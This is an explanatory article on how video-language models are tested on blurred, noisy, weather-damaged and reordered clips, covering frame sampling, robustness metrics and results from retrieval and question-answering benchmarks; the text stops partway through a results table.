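# Video-language models under frame-level and temporal corruptions

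## How video reaches a language model and how it gets damaged

A video-language model is a neural network that takes in a video clip and a piece of text and relates the two. Some contain a large language model and answer questions about the clip. Others only score how well a clip fits a written description, which is enough for searching a video collection. Researchers mostly test both kinds on clean footage. Real footage may have rain, a smeared lens, or a few seconds lost in transmission, so some researchers damage test clips on purpose and count how many answers or matches are still correct.

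Video-language models often still answer many questions correctly when the video is damaged, for several possible reasons. The undamaged frames may contain the same evidence as the damaged ones. The model may never have used what the damage destroyed, such as the order of the frames. For some questions, a person could pick the right option from the wording without watching the clip. Knowing what happens to a clip between the file and the answer helps to tell these cases apart, because software often discards most of the video before the model receives any of it.

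### From file to answer

A model might be asked a four-option question about a five-minute clip at 30 frames a second. The file holds the video in compressed form, so a decoder first turns it back into 9,000 still pictures. A damaged file may still decode, but with smears or blocks in the pictures. Decoding may also fail, leaving the model with no pictures on which to base its answer.

In the next step, frame sampling, a program called the video loader picks a limited number of stills, and the model receives only those. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of question answering on degraded clips, lists its sampling policies, which vary widely. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, got a target of two frames a second, with a minimum of 4 frames and a maximum of 768. Google's Gemma 4 and the open-weight model InternVL3.5 got 32 evenly spaced frames, however long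 the clip. VITA-1.5, an older model with 7 billion parameters, got one frame a second, up to 16 frames. For the commercial models behind Claude, GPT and Grok, the team extracted up to 32 stills itself and sent them as ordinary images.

*Accuracy Without Grounding* (Lee, 2026) audits how much benchmark scores depend on the video. It samples more sparsely, taking one frame every four seconds, up to 32. A ten-second clip therefore yields only its first and last frames. The table shows what some of these policies deliver, assuming that a loader spreads frames evenly when it hits its cap.

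| Policy | Frames from a 10-second clip | Frames from a 300-second clip | Average number inside a 3-second event of the long clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: 2 a second, at most 768 | 20 | 600 | 6 |
| VideoLLaMA3: 1 a second, at most 64 | 10 | 64 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 4, InternVL3.5: 32 at even intervals | 32 | 32 | 0.32 |
| VITA-1.5: 1 a second, at most 16 | 10 | 16 | 0.16 |
| Lee: 1 every 4 seconds, at most 32 | 2 | 32 | 0.32 |

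These settings apply to particular test runs. Another laboratory can run the same model with a different policy, and its results on damaged video may differ for that reason alone.

The loader also resizes the frames. He and colleagues gave the Qwen models a budget of 25,165,824 pixels for the whole video, enough for 32 frames at 1024 by 768 pixels each. With the 600 frames of the five-minute clip, each frame gets about 42,000 pixels, roughly 273 by 154 in widescreen. InternVL3.5 used 448 by 448 pixels for each of its 32 frames, nearly five times as many per frame. Dense sampling therefore captures an event in more frames but with less detail in each, and a caption or number plate may be lost before any corruption is applied. Shrinking a frame also averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels some fine-grained noise but leaves a wide blur or a large water drop mostly unchanged.

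A vision encoder then cuts each picture into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch in context. The encoder described in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) has about 543 million parameters and was trained on both images and video. Another module converts the patch vectors into visual tokens, which are the same size as the vectors that represent pieces of text, so the language model can process both in one sequence.

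Damage can spread while the model encodes the video. *TimeLens* (2025), a study of how video-language models locate moments in a video, reports that Qwen2.5-VL merges every two consecutive frames when it forms patches. A damaged frame therefore shares its tokens with the clean frame beside it, and a fault in every second frame affects the entire clip. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that its successor, Qwen3-VL, also sends features from intermediate layers of the encoder straight into the first three layers of the language model. This preserves low-level visual detail, but presumably passes on low-level damage as well.

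The language model also needs the time of each frame. *VidToC* (2026), a study of ways to compress visual tokens, describes two usual methods of supplying it. The first is a position code that gives each token numbers for time, height and width. In Qwen3-Omni, the time number increases by one for every 80 milliseconds of video, so the numbers for frames half a second apart differ by about six. The second is plain text, such as "10.2 seconds", which the loader writes before the tokens of each frame.

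The way frames are numbered or timestamped determines how a missing frame appears in the model's input. When a compression method discards tokens, it can keep the original numbering, with gaps, or renumber the remaining tokens consecutively, and *VidToC* treats this as a design choice to be tested. The same choice arises when frames go missing. Renumbering produces a shorter video with no visible gap, while real timestamps preserve the gap. Timestamps also matter when frames are shuffled. If each frame keeps its true timestamp when it moves, a model could in principle recover the original order, so shuffling may remove less information than the term suggests. He et al. sent their commercial models chronological images without timestamps, which left the order of the images as the only clue to time.

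Finally, the language model processes the question, the options and the visual tokens, and writes an answer. The prompt in *GRAPE-Bench* asks for only the letter of the option. A script then searches the reply for a letter and marks the reply wrong if it finds none. A model that replies that the scene is too dark to tell scores zero on that question, while one that guesses among four options scores a quarter on average. Multiple-choice tests of damaged video thus penalise models for admitting that they can't tell, which a cautious user might want them to do. Models can also give unusable replies when the video is undamaged. Qwen2-VL-7B returned no valid answer to 53 of the 600 questions that Lee drew from Video-MME, a general video benchmark, and those counted as failures.

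### Matching clips to text

Text-to-video retrieval produces a ranked list of clips rather than a written answer. In the common design, one encoder turns each clip into a single vector, called an embedding, and another turns the text query into a vector of the same length. Training pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. At test time, the system ranks every clip in a collection by the similarity of its embedding to the query's.

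Schiappa, Vyas and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Analysis of Video-Language Models Against Visual and Language Perturbations*, tested five models of this general type, two of which also let video and text features interact before the comparison. A corruption's effect also depends on how the model samples frames. FIT ("Frozen in Time"), for example, cuts a clip into four segments and takes one random frame from each, so shuffling frames within short stretches changes almost nothing in its input, regardless of how the model might use frame order.

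The usual score is recall at K, written R@K, which is the share of queries for which the right clip ranks among the top K. Random ranking gives an R@5 of only 0.5% in a collection of 1,000 clips, the size of one test set that Schiappa and colleagues used. R@5 doesn't change when the right clip drops from first place to fifth, but if it drops from fifth to sixth, the query counts as a failure. Because ranking depends on how clips compare with each other, damage that shifts every clip's embedding in the same direction can leave the order intact, while a smaller but uneven shift can change it.

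### Kinds of damage

Video damage can be sorted by how much of the clip it affects. Whole-clip corruption puts blur, noise, rain or some other fault on every frame. Partial corruption damages only some frames. Temporal corruption changes which frames appear or in what order, by dropping, repeating, replacing, reversing or shuffling them, though the individual frames may be undamaged.

Schiappa and colleagues instead group their visual perturbations by cause. They include four kinds of noise, three kinds of blur (zoom, defocus and motion), three camera faults (a fixed rotation, a changing rotation and a sideways shift) and three digital perturbations (JPEG compression and two older video formats). They also include five temporal changes: slower sampling, reversed sampling, shuffling frames within segments, shuffling whole segments, and a freeze that imitates a stalled stream. They apply each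 of these 18 kinds at five strengths, which gives the 90 perturbations they report.

He et al. built twelve corruptions with more attention to weather and optics, each at one fixed setting. Their rain and snow consist of several layers of particles that follow consistent paths from frame to frame, and their fog drifts over time. The night corruption dims the scene and adds headlights, glare and sensor noise. The wet-lens corruption adds droplets that bend the same parts of the picture in every frame, and motion blur averages neighbouring frames under a simulated camera shake. For transmission faults, the team corrupted the encoded stream itself, and decoding it produced the smears.

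All of these count as whole-clip corruption, or nearly so, but they differ in whether other frames show what one frame hides. A falling raindrop that covers a traffic light in one frame has moved by the next, so extra frames help. A droplet on the lens stays in place, and if the camera and the traffic light are both still, it can hide the light for the entire clip, in which case extra frames don't help.

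The effect of damage also depends on whether it happens before or after the loader samples frames. If someone blacks out one of the 9,000 frames in the five-minute clip and the loader then picks 32, the chance that the black frame reaches the model is 32 in 9,000, or about one in 280. If someone blacks out one of the 32 sampled frames instead, it always reaches the model. Both procedures could be described as damaging one frame, so a claim that a model tolerates missing frames means little unless it specifies whether the frames were removed before or after sampling.

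### What the scores measure

The simplest measure for question answering is the paired accuracy change, which is accuracy on the corrupted clips minus accuracy on the clean versions for the same questions, in percentage points. Pairing matters when corruptions are applied to different source videos, as rain and a wet lens were in He and colleagues' tests of 23 open-weight models. On average, the wet lens lowered accuracy by 10.6 points, from 82.1% to 71.5%, and rain lowered it by 8.9 points, from 72.0% to 63.2%. Accuracy was lower under rain even though rain caused the smaller drop, because the models were already less accurate on the clean versions of those videos.

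A paired change is still a net figure. If damage makes 40 correct answers wrong and happens to make 35 wrong ones correct, the number of correct answers falls by five, although 75 outcomes have changed. The same paired results can be used to count the changes in each direction separately.

For retrieval, Schiappa and colleagues define two scores. Write R<sub>c</sub> for recall on clean clips and R<sub>p</sub> for recall on perturbed ones, both in per cent. Then

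absolute robustness = 1 − (R<sub>c</sub> − R<sub>p</sub>) / 100

relative robustness = 1 − (R<sub>c</sub> − R<sub>p</sub>) / R<sub>c</sub> = R<sub>p</sub> / R<sub>c</sub>

A value of 1 means no loss, and a value above 1 means the model did better on the damaged clips. Absolute and relative robustness can rank models differently. A model that falls from 40% to 30% has an absolute robustness of 0.90 and a relative robustness of 0.75, while one that falls from 10% to 5% has 0.95 and 0.50. The weaker model gets the higher absolute score because its accuracy could fall by at most 10 points. UniVL shows the same pattern on cooking videos in the tables of Schiappa and colleagues, with 0.91 absolute and 0.50 relative robustness without task-specific training, and 0.80 and 0.55 after training on those videos.

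Relative robustness works poorly for multiple-choice questions because guessing alone yields 25% with four options and 20% with five. With four options, a model that falls from 80% to 25% has lost everything it got from the clip, yet R<sub>p</sub> / R<sub>c</sub> is still 0.31. One remedy is to subtract the guessing score g from both scores and report (A<sub>p</sub> − g) / (A<sub>c</sub> − g), where A is accuracy. A fall from 80% to 60% then leaves 0.64 of the original advantage over guessing, compared with an uncorrected ratio of 0.75.

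Lucky guesses also make the measured loss smaller than the true loss. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions, and damage removes the evidence for 20 that the model used to answer correctly from the video. If the model now guesses on those 20, it gets about five right, so its score falls by about 15 points instead of 20. With m options, the measured loss is the true loss times 1 − 1/m. Accuracy also has less room to fall on hard questions, where it is already low on clean video, a caution that He and colleagues raise because their hardest questions show the smallest drops.

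The true floor is often above chance because wording and common sense can favour one option. The blank-screen baseline estimates this floor by replacing every frame with black, keeping the question and options, and measuring accuracy again. Lee calls accuracy on the original video minus this baseline the visual dependency gap (VDG). For a single question, the VDG is +1 if the model is right only with the video, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 if the video makes no difference. A question that scores +1 is a video-dependent question for that model, but another model may fail it with the video or solve it without.

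### The arithmetic of redundancy

Temporal redundancy means that the same evidence appears in several frames, so that losing one need not lose the evidence. Suppose that it appears in k of the sampled frames, that any one clean copy is enough, and that damage ruins each frame independently with probability p. All k copies fail with probability p<sup>k</sup>, so some clean evidence survives with probability

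1 − p<sup>k</sup>.

With p = 0.5, the chance that at least one copy survives is 50% for a single copy, 75% for two and about 94% for four. Even if damage ruins 80% of the frames, sixteen copies give a 97% chance that at least one survives.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that frames are damaged independently. If one cause damages all the frames together, as a fixed droplet or a uniform blur does, the chance of survival stays at 1 − p however large k becomes. Many real faults fall between these extremes because they damage runs of consecutive frames. Suppose exactly half of 32 sampled frames go black, and the evidence occupies four consecutive frames in the middle. If the 16 black frames fall at random, at least one of the four survives about 95% of the time. If the black frames form one unbroken block, placed at random, 13 of its 17 possible positions cover all four, and the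 evidence survives only 24% of the time. Both cases corrupt 50% of the frames, so a study that reports only that percentage leaves out the most important information, which is how the corrupted frames are grouped.

Redundancy between frames helps less when a question requires several pieces of evidence. To tell whether a cup fell before a door opened, a model needs a usable view of both events. If each event appears in four frames and p is 0.5, the chance of getting both is 0.94<sup>2</sup>, or about 88%. To count five passing cars that appear in two frames each, the model needs a usable view of all five, and the chance drops to 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or about 24%. As corruption increases, counting and ordering should therefore suffer sooner than scene recognition, even for a model that uses every frame perfectly.

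The value of k depends on the loader as much as on the video. With 32 frames over 300 seconds, the gap between samples is about 9.4 seconds. A three-second event at a random moment appears in one sampled frame with probability 3/9.4, or roughly one time in three, and never appears in two. At two frames a second, the same event appears in six frames, and with p = 0.5 at least one survives 98% of the time. Two models may therefore differ sharply in measured robustness only because one loader supplied six frames of the event and the other usually supplied none.

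Clean scores don't reveal that last case. If the sampler misses the event in the clean clip, the model probably fails the question or guesses the answer, so damaging the clip can't lower its score much and the paired change is near zero. In a table of results, a model that never received the evidence can therefore look as robust as one that received it six times.

### The arithmetic of dilution

A model's score may also stay stable because many of the questions don't depend on the video. Let v be the share of questions that are video-dependent for a model, and b the share of those that it stops answering correctly when the video is damaged. If nothing else changes, total accuracy falls by v × b. If v is 30% and b is 10%, accuracy falls by only 3 points, even though the damage makes the model fail 10% of the video-dependent questions.

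Thirty per cent is a realistic value. Lee counted the questions that models answered correctly with the video but not with a black screen, and these made up about 31% of Video-MME and 28% of MVBench. The models either answered the rest correctly even with a black screen or got them wrong with the video.

Small net changes are also hard to distinguish from noise. On 600 questions, a 3-point fall is 18 questions. Suppose 39 answers changed from right to wrong and 21 from wrong to right. If the corruption had no real effect, chance alone would typically move the net result of those 60 changes by about √60, or nearly 8 questions. The fall is a little over twice that, which most researchers would accept as an effect, though with some reservations. In a category of 100 questions, the same rates give a net loss of three, which is about as much as chance alone would produce. A benchmark of this kind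 can therefore show no significant change even when there is a good deal of visual failure.

Redundant frames and questions that don't depend on the video both hide damage, and their effects multiply. If 30% of questions depend on the video, four frames each contain the evidence for each of those questions, and every sampled frame has an independent 50% chance of being ruined, then one in sixteen of those questions loses all its evidence. That is 1.9% of all questions, and because the model can still guess correctly among four options, the score falls by only 1.4 points. If only one frame contained the evidence, the score would fall by about 11 points. The total score alone isn't enough to recover these numbers, because the score of a model that ignored the video would also stay flat.

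### Telling the explanations apart

Comparing how a model responds to several kinds of damage on the same questions separates the explanations. If redundancy protects the score, losing scattered frames should lower it only slightly, while removing every frame of the decisive event should lower it a lot. The comparison needs a control that removes the same number of frames from elsewhere in the clip, because shortening the video or leaving gaps in it may itself lower the score.

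A model may also treat the clip as a bag of frames, using the content of the frames but ignoring their order. Shuffling the frames is the natural test for this, but only on questions whose answers depend on order. A model should still be able to answer a question about the colour of a car after a shuffle, whether or not it uses frame order. A model that treats the clip as a bag of frames can also benefit from redundancy, so the two explanations are compatible, and many results fit both.

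If a model does not use the video, damaging the video should not change its score, and replacing it with a blank screen is the most direct test. But a black clip is an unusual input, and a model that replies that it can see nothing scores zero, which lowers the baseline below what the model could have scored from the wording of the questions alone.

The predictions below concern accuracy on the same questions before and after the damage, and they assume that the clean sample contained the evidence.

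| Damage | Redundancy protects | The model uses a bag of frames | The video is not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-clip blur | Falls where the answer needs fine detail, since every copy suffers | Falls where the answer needs fine detail | No change |
| Partial corruption | Little change until few clean copies remain | Depends on how many frames show the content | No change |
| Removal of the key event | Falls, since all copies go together | Falls, since the content is gone | No change |
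| Shuffling | Falls on questions about order, if the model uses order | No change, even on questions about order | No change |
| Blank screen | Falls to what guessing and wording allow | Falls to what guessing and wording allow | No change |

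## Text-to-video retrieval under controlled corruption

Researchers who test retrieval on corrupted clips took their method from classification benchmarks. ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark for image classifiers, applies a fixed list of corruptions to clean test images, each at five strengths, and measures how much accuracy a model keeps. Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, did the same for video classifiers, which give each clip one label from a list of actions.

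### The classification benchmarks

Yi and colleagues built Mini Kinetics-C from 200 classes of Kinetics, a collection of short clips of human activities, and Mini SSV2-C from 87 classes of Something-Something V2 (SSV2), in which people handle everyday objects. They used both because the setting often reveals the action in Kinetics, whereas SSV2 has less background and its labels depend more on changes over time. For example, picking up a cup and putting it down can produce nearly the same frames in opposite order.

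Each benchmark has twelve corruptions at five strengths. Six "spatial" corruptions depend on one frame at a time: shot noise, rain, fog, and changes in contrast, brightness and saturation. Six "temporal" corruptions depend on several consecutive frames: motion blur, two modes of H.265 compression, bit errors, packet loss and a change of frame rate. This is a broad use of "temporal", since none of the corruptions shuffles or reverses a clip and only the frame-rate change is designed to alter which frames appear.

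The team trained eight architectures on clean video and measured the share of clean accuracy each kept on corrupted clips. Under spatial corruption, the seven convolutional networks kept similar shares on both datasets, 68% to 76% on Kinetics and 68% to 77% on SSV2. Under temporal corruption, they kept 84% to 88% on Kinetics but only 79% to 82% on SSV2. TimeSformer, the one transformer, kept the most in every case. The datasets differed most when the frame rate changed. All eight models lost only 0.7 to 1.9 points on Kinetics, while on SSV2 the convolutional networks lost 9.5 to 11.9 points and TimeSformer lost 3.4. Apparently the SSV2 models relied on timing and the Kinetics models made little use of it.

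Yi and colleagues also conclude that models with higher clean accuracy are more robust to temporal corruption. This is partly because these models start from a higher score. TAM was the most accurate model on clean SSV2 clips, but it kept a smaller share of its accuracy under the temporal corruptions than five of the other six convolutional networks.

*A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2022) tested models on shuffled, reversed and frozen clips. X3D, a small convolutional network, kept 94% of its accuracy under these temporal changes on Kinetics but 61% on SSV2. Under noise it kept 62% on Kinetics and 67% on SSV2, so SSV2 wasn't simply the more fragile dataset. SlowFast, another convolutional network, kept 93% on Kinetics and 48% on SSV2 under temporal changes, but its score under noise was also lower on SSV2, at 22% compared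 with 53%, so its case is less clear.

### MSRVTT-P and YouCook2-P

In a retrieval study that first appeared in 2022, Schiappa and colleagues applied the same 18 visual perturbations to two collections of captioned clips. MSRVTT-P starts from 1,000 test clips of about ten seconds, each from a different video. YouCook2-P starts from 3,305 clips cut from 457 cooking videos. Many of these clips show the same kitchen and cook as several others, which makes them harder to tell apart. The team also wrote 35 text perturbations, such as typos, synonyms, dropped nouns or verbs, shuffled words and swapped genders. YouCook2-P uses 31 of these because its captions don't mention gender.

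Four of the five models (MIL-NCE, VideoClip, UniVL and COOT) get their visual features from the same convolutional network, S3D. The fifth, FIT, runs a vision transformer on four frames. Some models appear in several versions: zero-shot (pre-trained on other data only), fine-tuned on the target dataset, or trained on that dataset from scratch. The table gives each model's relative robustness on MSRVTT-P, which is the share of its clean R@5 that it keeps under corruption, averaged over the types and strengths of corruption in each family. COOT is missing because it was tested only on YouCook2.

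| Model | Noise | Blur | Digital | Camera | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT, zero-shot | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| FIT, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| MIL-NCE, zero-shot | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| UniVL, zero-shot | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| UniVL, fine-tuned | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| VideoClip, zero-shot | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
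| VideoClip, fine-tuned | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Noise harms the models that use S3D far more than any other corruption does. Judging from the published robustness scores, fine-tuned VideoClip found the right clip in its top five for roughly 53% of queries on clean video, 50% under temporal changes and 14% under noise. People can still recognise most of the noisy clips. The low noise scores of MIL-NCE, UniVL and VideoClip are not really independent findings, because all three models use S3D and a weakness in it would affect them all.

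Schiappa and colleagues suggest that FIT does better because it uses a vision transformer. But FIT also learned from different data, including still images, and takes far fewer frames, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. Pre-training is probably not the main reason, because without it FIT still scored 0.73 under noise, compared with 0.24 for VideoClip. FIT's advantage may also be limited to easy datasets. Its zero-shot R@5 was only 7.5% on clean YouCook2 clips, and the team did not test it on corrupted ones.

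Damaged captions generally did less harm than damaged clips. On MSRVTT-P, every model kept an average of 85% to 92% of its R@5 under the more realistic text perturbations, compared with 60% to 91% when the video was perturbed. Misspellings and other character changes left 71% to 81%, while changes of style, such as a passive sentence, left 90% or more. Dropping nouns, verbs or both did the most harm, leaving 33% to 57%. COOT was unusually sensitive to realistic text changes on YouCook2, where it kept only 44%. The team links this to its use of text features from a separate model that COOT does not fine-tune.

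Corrupting both the video and the text can reduce retrieval performance more than corrupting either alone. Zero-shot FIT scored 1.00 when an irrelevant phrase preceded the caption and 0.98 under JPEG compression, but 0.89 with both. On YouCook2, models kept 27% to 42% of their clean R@5 under the tested combinations of video and text corruption.

### Do the models ignore motion?

Schiappa and colleagues concluded from the high temporal scores that the models attend more to scenes and objects than to motion and activity. How strongly the scores support this conclusion depends on what each perturbation removes.

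The freeze perturbation keeps between 40% and 2.5% of a clip's frames and repeats each one until the next kept frame. At the strongest setting, a ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has only seven or eight distinct frames. The models still retrieved most of the clips they had retrieved without the corruption, so a few frames were usually enough. Temporal redundancy explains this without any assumption about how a model handles frame order, since the remaining frames may all show, for example, the same gymnast in the same hall.

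Shuffling within segments is a better test of order, but it is unclear how strongly it disrupts that order. The study lists segment lengths of 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 and calls the shortest the most severe. If these numbers count frames, the ranking is backwards, because shuffling pairs of neighbouring frames changes almost nothing. Even in 32-frame segments, a frame moves by about a second at most. The ranking would make sense if the numbers counted segments per clip. In either case, FIT's score of 1.00 or more adds little evidence because FIT samples so few frames.

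Box jumbling on YouCook2 is an apparent exception. It cuts a video into segments and shuffles them, and none of the models were robust to it. But the shuffling rearranged the whole cooking video while the caption's start and end times stayed fixed, so a caption about chopping onions could then point to footage of someone frying fish. The drop shows that the models need the right footage, but it isn't evidence that they use its order. It also lowers the average for temporal perturbations, under which fine-tuned UniVL lost about 20 points of R@5 on YouCook2 and 5 on MSRVTT. Shuffling frames within the captioned stretch had little effect on YouCook2 too.

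The same result would appear if the captions depended only weakly on order. For the study's example caption "a little girl does gymnastics", the girl and the gymnastics are probably enough to identify the right clip among 1,000 from different videos. A model that understood motion perfectly would therefore also find it after a shuffle. The classification results support this reading, because reordering barely affected X3D on Kinetics but cut its accuracy by more than a third on SSV2, where the labels require sensitivity to order.

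The text results have the same weakness. Models often retrieved the right clip after the team shuffled the caption's words or changed "does gymnastics" to "does not gymnastics". Swapping a noun hurt retrieval more than swapping an adjective, which Schiappa and colleagues take as further evidence that models look for objects. But the collection has only one gymnastics clip to match the negated caption, and that clip is still the best match because no other clip clearly shows a girl not doing gymnastics. Ranking can test whether a model understood "not" only if the collection contains a clip that fits the negated caption better.

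YouCook2 is somewhat stronger evidence for the claim, since its clips have close neighbours from the same video, and a model might need the action to tell them apart. But cooking steps also differ in their ingredients and tools, and the captions contain about twice as many nouns as those in MSRVTT. A decisive test would pair clips that share their objects but differ in direction, such as a door opening and a door closing, and check whether reversing a clip moves it closer to the other caption. Without such pairs, the study shows only that scenes and objects are sufficient for these two collections, not whether the models could have used motion if they had needed it.

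### Ranking is harsher than choosing

Retrieval has no answer options to guess from, so a model rarely finds the right clip by chance when corruption removes the evidence it needs. The right clip must also rank above the clips most similar to it, and a larger collection contains more of those.

The same loss of detail can do much more harm when there are more wrong candidates. Suppose damage gives each wrong candidate an independent 1% chance of scoring above the right one. With four wrong options, the right one still wins about 96% of the time. With 999 wrong clips, about ten score higher on average, and the right clip reaches the top five only about 3% of the time.

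Schiappa and colleagues tested fine-tuned VideoClip on multiple-choice questions about MSRVTT clips and on retrieval. On the questions, it kept 49% of its accuracy under noise and 78% under blur. In retrieval, it kept 26% and 59% of its R@5. Under temporal corruptions, it kept 95% on both tests. Part of the gap comes from correct guesses on the multiple-choice questions, and the rest presumably arises because the wrong candidates in retrieval are harder to distinguish from the right one. A robustness score from question answering therefore doesn't carry over to retrieval, even for the same model and type of corruption.

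In many retrieval systems, a clip's embedding is the average of its frame vectors. If corruption shifts m of n frame vectors by the same amount d, the average moves by (m/n)d, so corrupting two of twelve frames moves it by d/6. Random errors that differ from frame to frame partly cancel in the average, but whole-clip corruption can shift every frame the same way, in which case averaging removes none of the shift.

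The shifted vector affects every comparison that involves the clip. If the similarity score is a simple dot product, a query q gives the damaged clip a score of q·v + q·d, where v is the clean vector and d is the shift. A shift common to the whole collection adds the same q·d to every score, so it does not change the ranking. This matters for MSRVTT-P because Schiappa and colleagues apply the same kind and strength of damage to the whole test collection. In a real archive, one noisy clip may be ranked against thousands of clean ones, and its shift can then change its rank.

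### Damaged clips as queries

*Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reverses the search, using a damaged clip as the query and ranking clean captions. Its benchmark, MLVP, has twelve video perturbations at five strengths. Some are familiar, such as noise, fog and H.264 compression. Others are more complex: one pipeline finds and covers the main object in a clip, another splices in a similar-looking snippet from elsewhere, and "temporal scrambling" trims and reorders chunks. The main results are for two models from 2022, CLIP4Clip and X-Pool. The table gives R@1, in per cent, at the highest strength.

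| Perturbation | CLIP4Clip, MSRVTT | X-Pool, MSRVTT | CLIP4Clip, ActivityNet | X-Pool, ActivityNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 8.7 | 10.3 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Defocus | 5.2 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| H.264 compression | 26.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 | 29.3 |
| Inserted event | 22.2 | 30.3 | 9.8 | 22.6 |
| Temporal scrambling | 32.8 | 33.6 | 24.0 | 23.4 |

The contrast between noise and reordering thus reappears with different models and in the opposite search direction. On MSRVTT, scrambling is the mildest of all twelve perturbations for both models. On ActivityNet, where the videos are longer and a whole paragraph describes each one, scrambling does more harm than compression. Order may matter more there, or trimming may remove events that the paragraph mentions. Scrambling both reorders and trims the videos, so the scores can't separate these explanations.

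How a model pools frames affects how well it handles clips that are only partly corrupted. CLIP4Clip uses a simple similarity between one vector for the whole clip and one for each caption, so an inserted event affects every comparison. X-Pool uses the caption to weight the frames and can give less weight to those that don't fit. The two models score within two points of each other under noise and scrambling, but with an inserted event X-Pool leads by 8 points on MSRVTT and almost 13 on ActivityNet. Weighting helps little against noise because every frame is corrupted.

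Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the loss to hubs, which are captions that rank near the top for many unrelated clips. They counted how often each caption appeared in the top 15 results, and the counts were fairly even for clean clips but very uneven under Gaussian noise. The reason may be that many damaged clips share a shift d, which adds t·d to the dot product of each clip with a caption t, so the same few captions with the largest t·d rise in the rankings. The team's plots also show the vectors of damaged clips bunching together, which would have the same effect.

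Their remedy, HAT-VTR, uses test-time adaptation, in which the system adjusts to incoming queries without access to the correct answers. It keeps a memory of recent similarity scores and lowers the scores of captions that attract too many queries. It also updates a small set of parameters in the query encoder. On MSRVTT at the highest corruption strength, HAT-VTR raised CLIP4Clip's average R@1 from 17.0% to 26.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method. Under Gaussian noise, R@1 rose from 8.7% to 23.1%. Under scrambling, it rose only from 32.8% to 33.1%, which fits the explanation, since the team found a weaker hub problem there. Each query took about 32 milliseconds instead of 2.

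Some of this gain probably doesn't come from repairing damage, because the same method also helped on undamaged MSRVTT clips. There it raised the R@1 of CLIP, an image-text model not trained on the dataset, from 26.5% to 35.4%. The test set may also suit the method unusually well. When each caption belongs to one clip, a caption that ranks high for many clips must be wrong for most of them. In a real search service, a caption may rank high for many clips because many people upload the same kind of video, and lowering its score could then make the results worse.

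Zhang and colleagues damage only the captions in their text-to-video tests with corrupted queries. The detailed figures for the more common case, a typed query and a collection of damaged clips, still come from the 2022 study, which tested models from 2020 and 2021. Newer systems, including embedding models built on large multimodal language models, have replaced those models, and the old scores are a poor guide to how the newer systems handle noise. Scores may still stay flat under shuffling, however, because that result depends partly on the captions, and a better model could still find the clip from little more than the girl and the gymnastics.

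## Question answering when a whole clip is degraded

Degraded video hurts question answering less than retrieval when a model only has to pick one of a few options. Two 2026 benchmarks, GRAPE-Bench and PVRBench, measure how much question-answering accuracy models lose when a whole clip is degraded.

### How GRAPE-Bench pairs clips and questions

The synthetic part of GRAPE-Bench has 10,841 samples, each with a clean and a corrupted version of the same clip and three multiple-choice questions, for a total of 32,523 questions. Both versions have the same questions, options and correct answers, so any difference in accuracy comes from the corruption.

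The three questions differ in how much reasoning they require, and a model answers each one without seeing the other two. Level 1 (L1) questions are about a prominent object or event. L2 questions are about a specific property, action or relation, and L3 questions require the model to combine several observations. For one rainy driving clip, the L1 question is whether the car carrying the camera stopped for a red light. The L2 question is how a two-wheeler moved relative to its original lane, and the L3 question is how many vehicles were queuing on the left at the start. Nine in ten models got the L3 question wrong.

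The team took 3,000 samples from VRU-Accident, a dataset of traffic accidents, and added rain, snow, fog or night to them. The other 7,841 come from four general video datasets (NExT-QA, STAR, EgoSchema and Video-MME), and each received one of the remaining eight corruptions.

An automatic pipeline wrote the questions from sampled frames and checked six things: whether the options were well formed, whether the questions were self-contained and in the right order of difficulty, whether they repeated each other, whether the frames supported the answer, whether the question needed the video, and whether the wrong options were plausible. The pipeline revised the questions that failed and checked them again. 10,818 samples eventually passed, and the team corrected the other 23 by hand. Any remaining wrong answer keys would lower accuracy on the clean clips and make the measured losses smaller.

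The check on whether a question needs the video matters most for interpreting the results. A model is given the question without the video or the options, and the question fails the check if the model can answer it from prior knowledge. This removes questions such as what colour a stop sign is. The tested models could still guess from the four options they see, because one may seem more likely than the others. The separate check on wrong options should reduce this problem, but GRAPE-Bench has no blank-screen baseline to measure how much of it remains. The checks also don't establish that a question needs more than one frame.

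### Losses by type of corruption

All 23 open-weight models were less accurate on the corrupted clips. Over all questions, the drop in accuracy ranged from 7.8 points for Qwen3.6-27B to 11.4 for VideoLLaMA3. The table gives He and colleagues' averages over the 23 models for ten of the corruptions, with accuracy in per cent and changes in points. The other two, low bitrate and bit errors, lowered accuracy by an average of 11.0 and 4.4 points.

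| Corruption | Clips | Clean | Corrupted | Change | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass occlusion | Daily life | 80.8 | 60.6 | −20.1 | −27.1 | −19.3 | −14.0 |
| Defocus | Daily life | 81.6 | 67.5 | −14.1 | −17.5 | −14.3 | −10.6 |
| Wet lens | Daily life | 82.1 | 71.5 | −10.6 | −12.3 | −11.2 | −8.3 |
| Underexposure | Daily life | 80.7 | 71.1 | −9.6 | −11.8 | −9.7 | −7.4 |
| Motion blur | Daily life | 80.6 | 73.5 | −7.1 | −7.8 | −7.9 | −5.6 |
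| Overexposure | Daily life | 81.6 | 75.9 | −5.7 | −6.9 | −5.5 | −4.7 |
| Snow | Driving | 70.9 | 61.4 | −9.5 | −13.9 | −7.7 | −6.7 |
| Rain | Driving | 72.0 | 63.2 | −8.9 | −12.2 | −7.5 | −7.0 |
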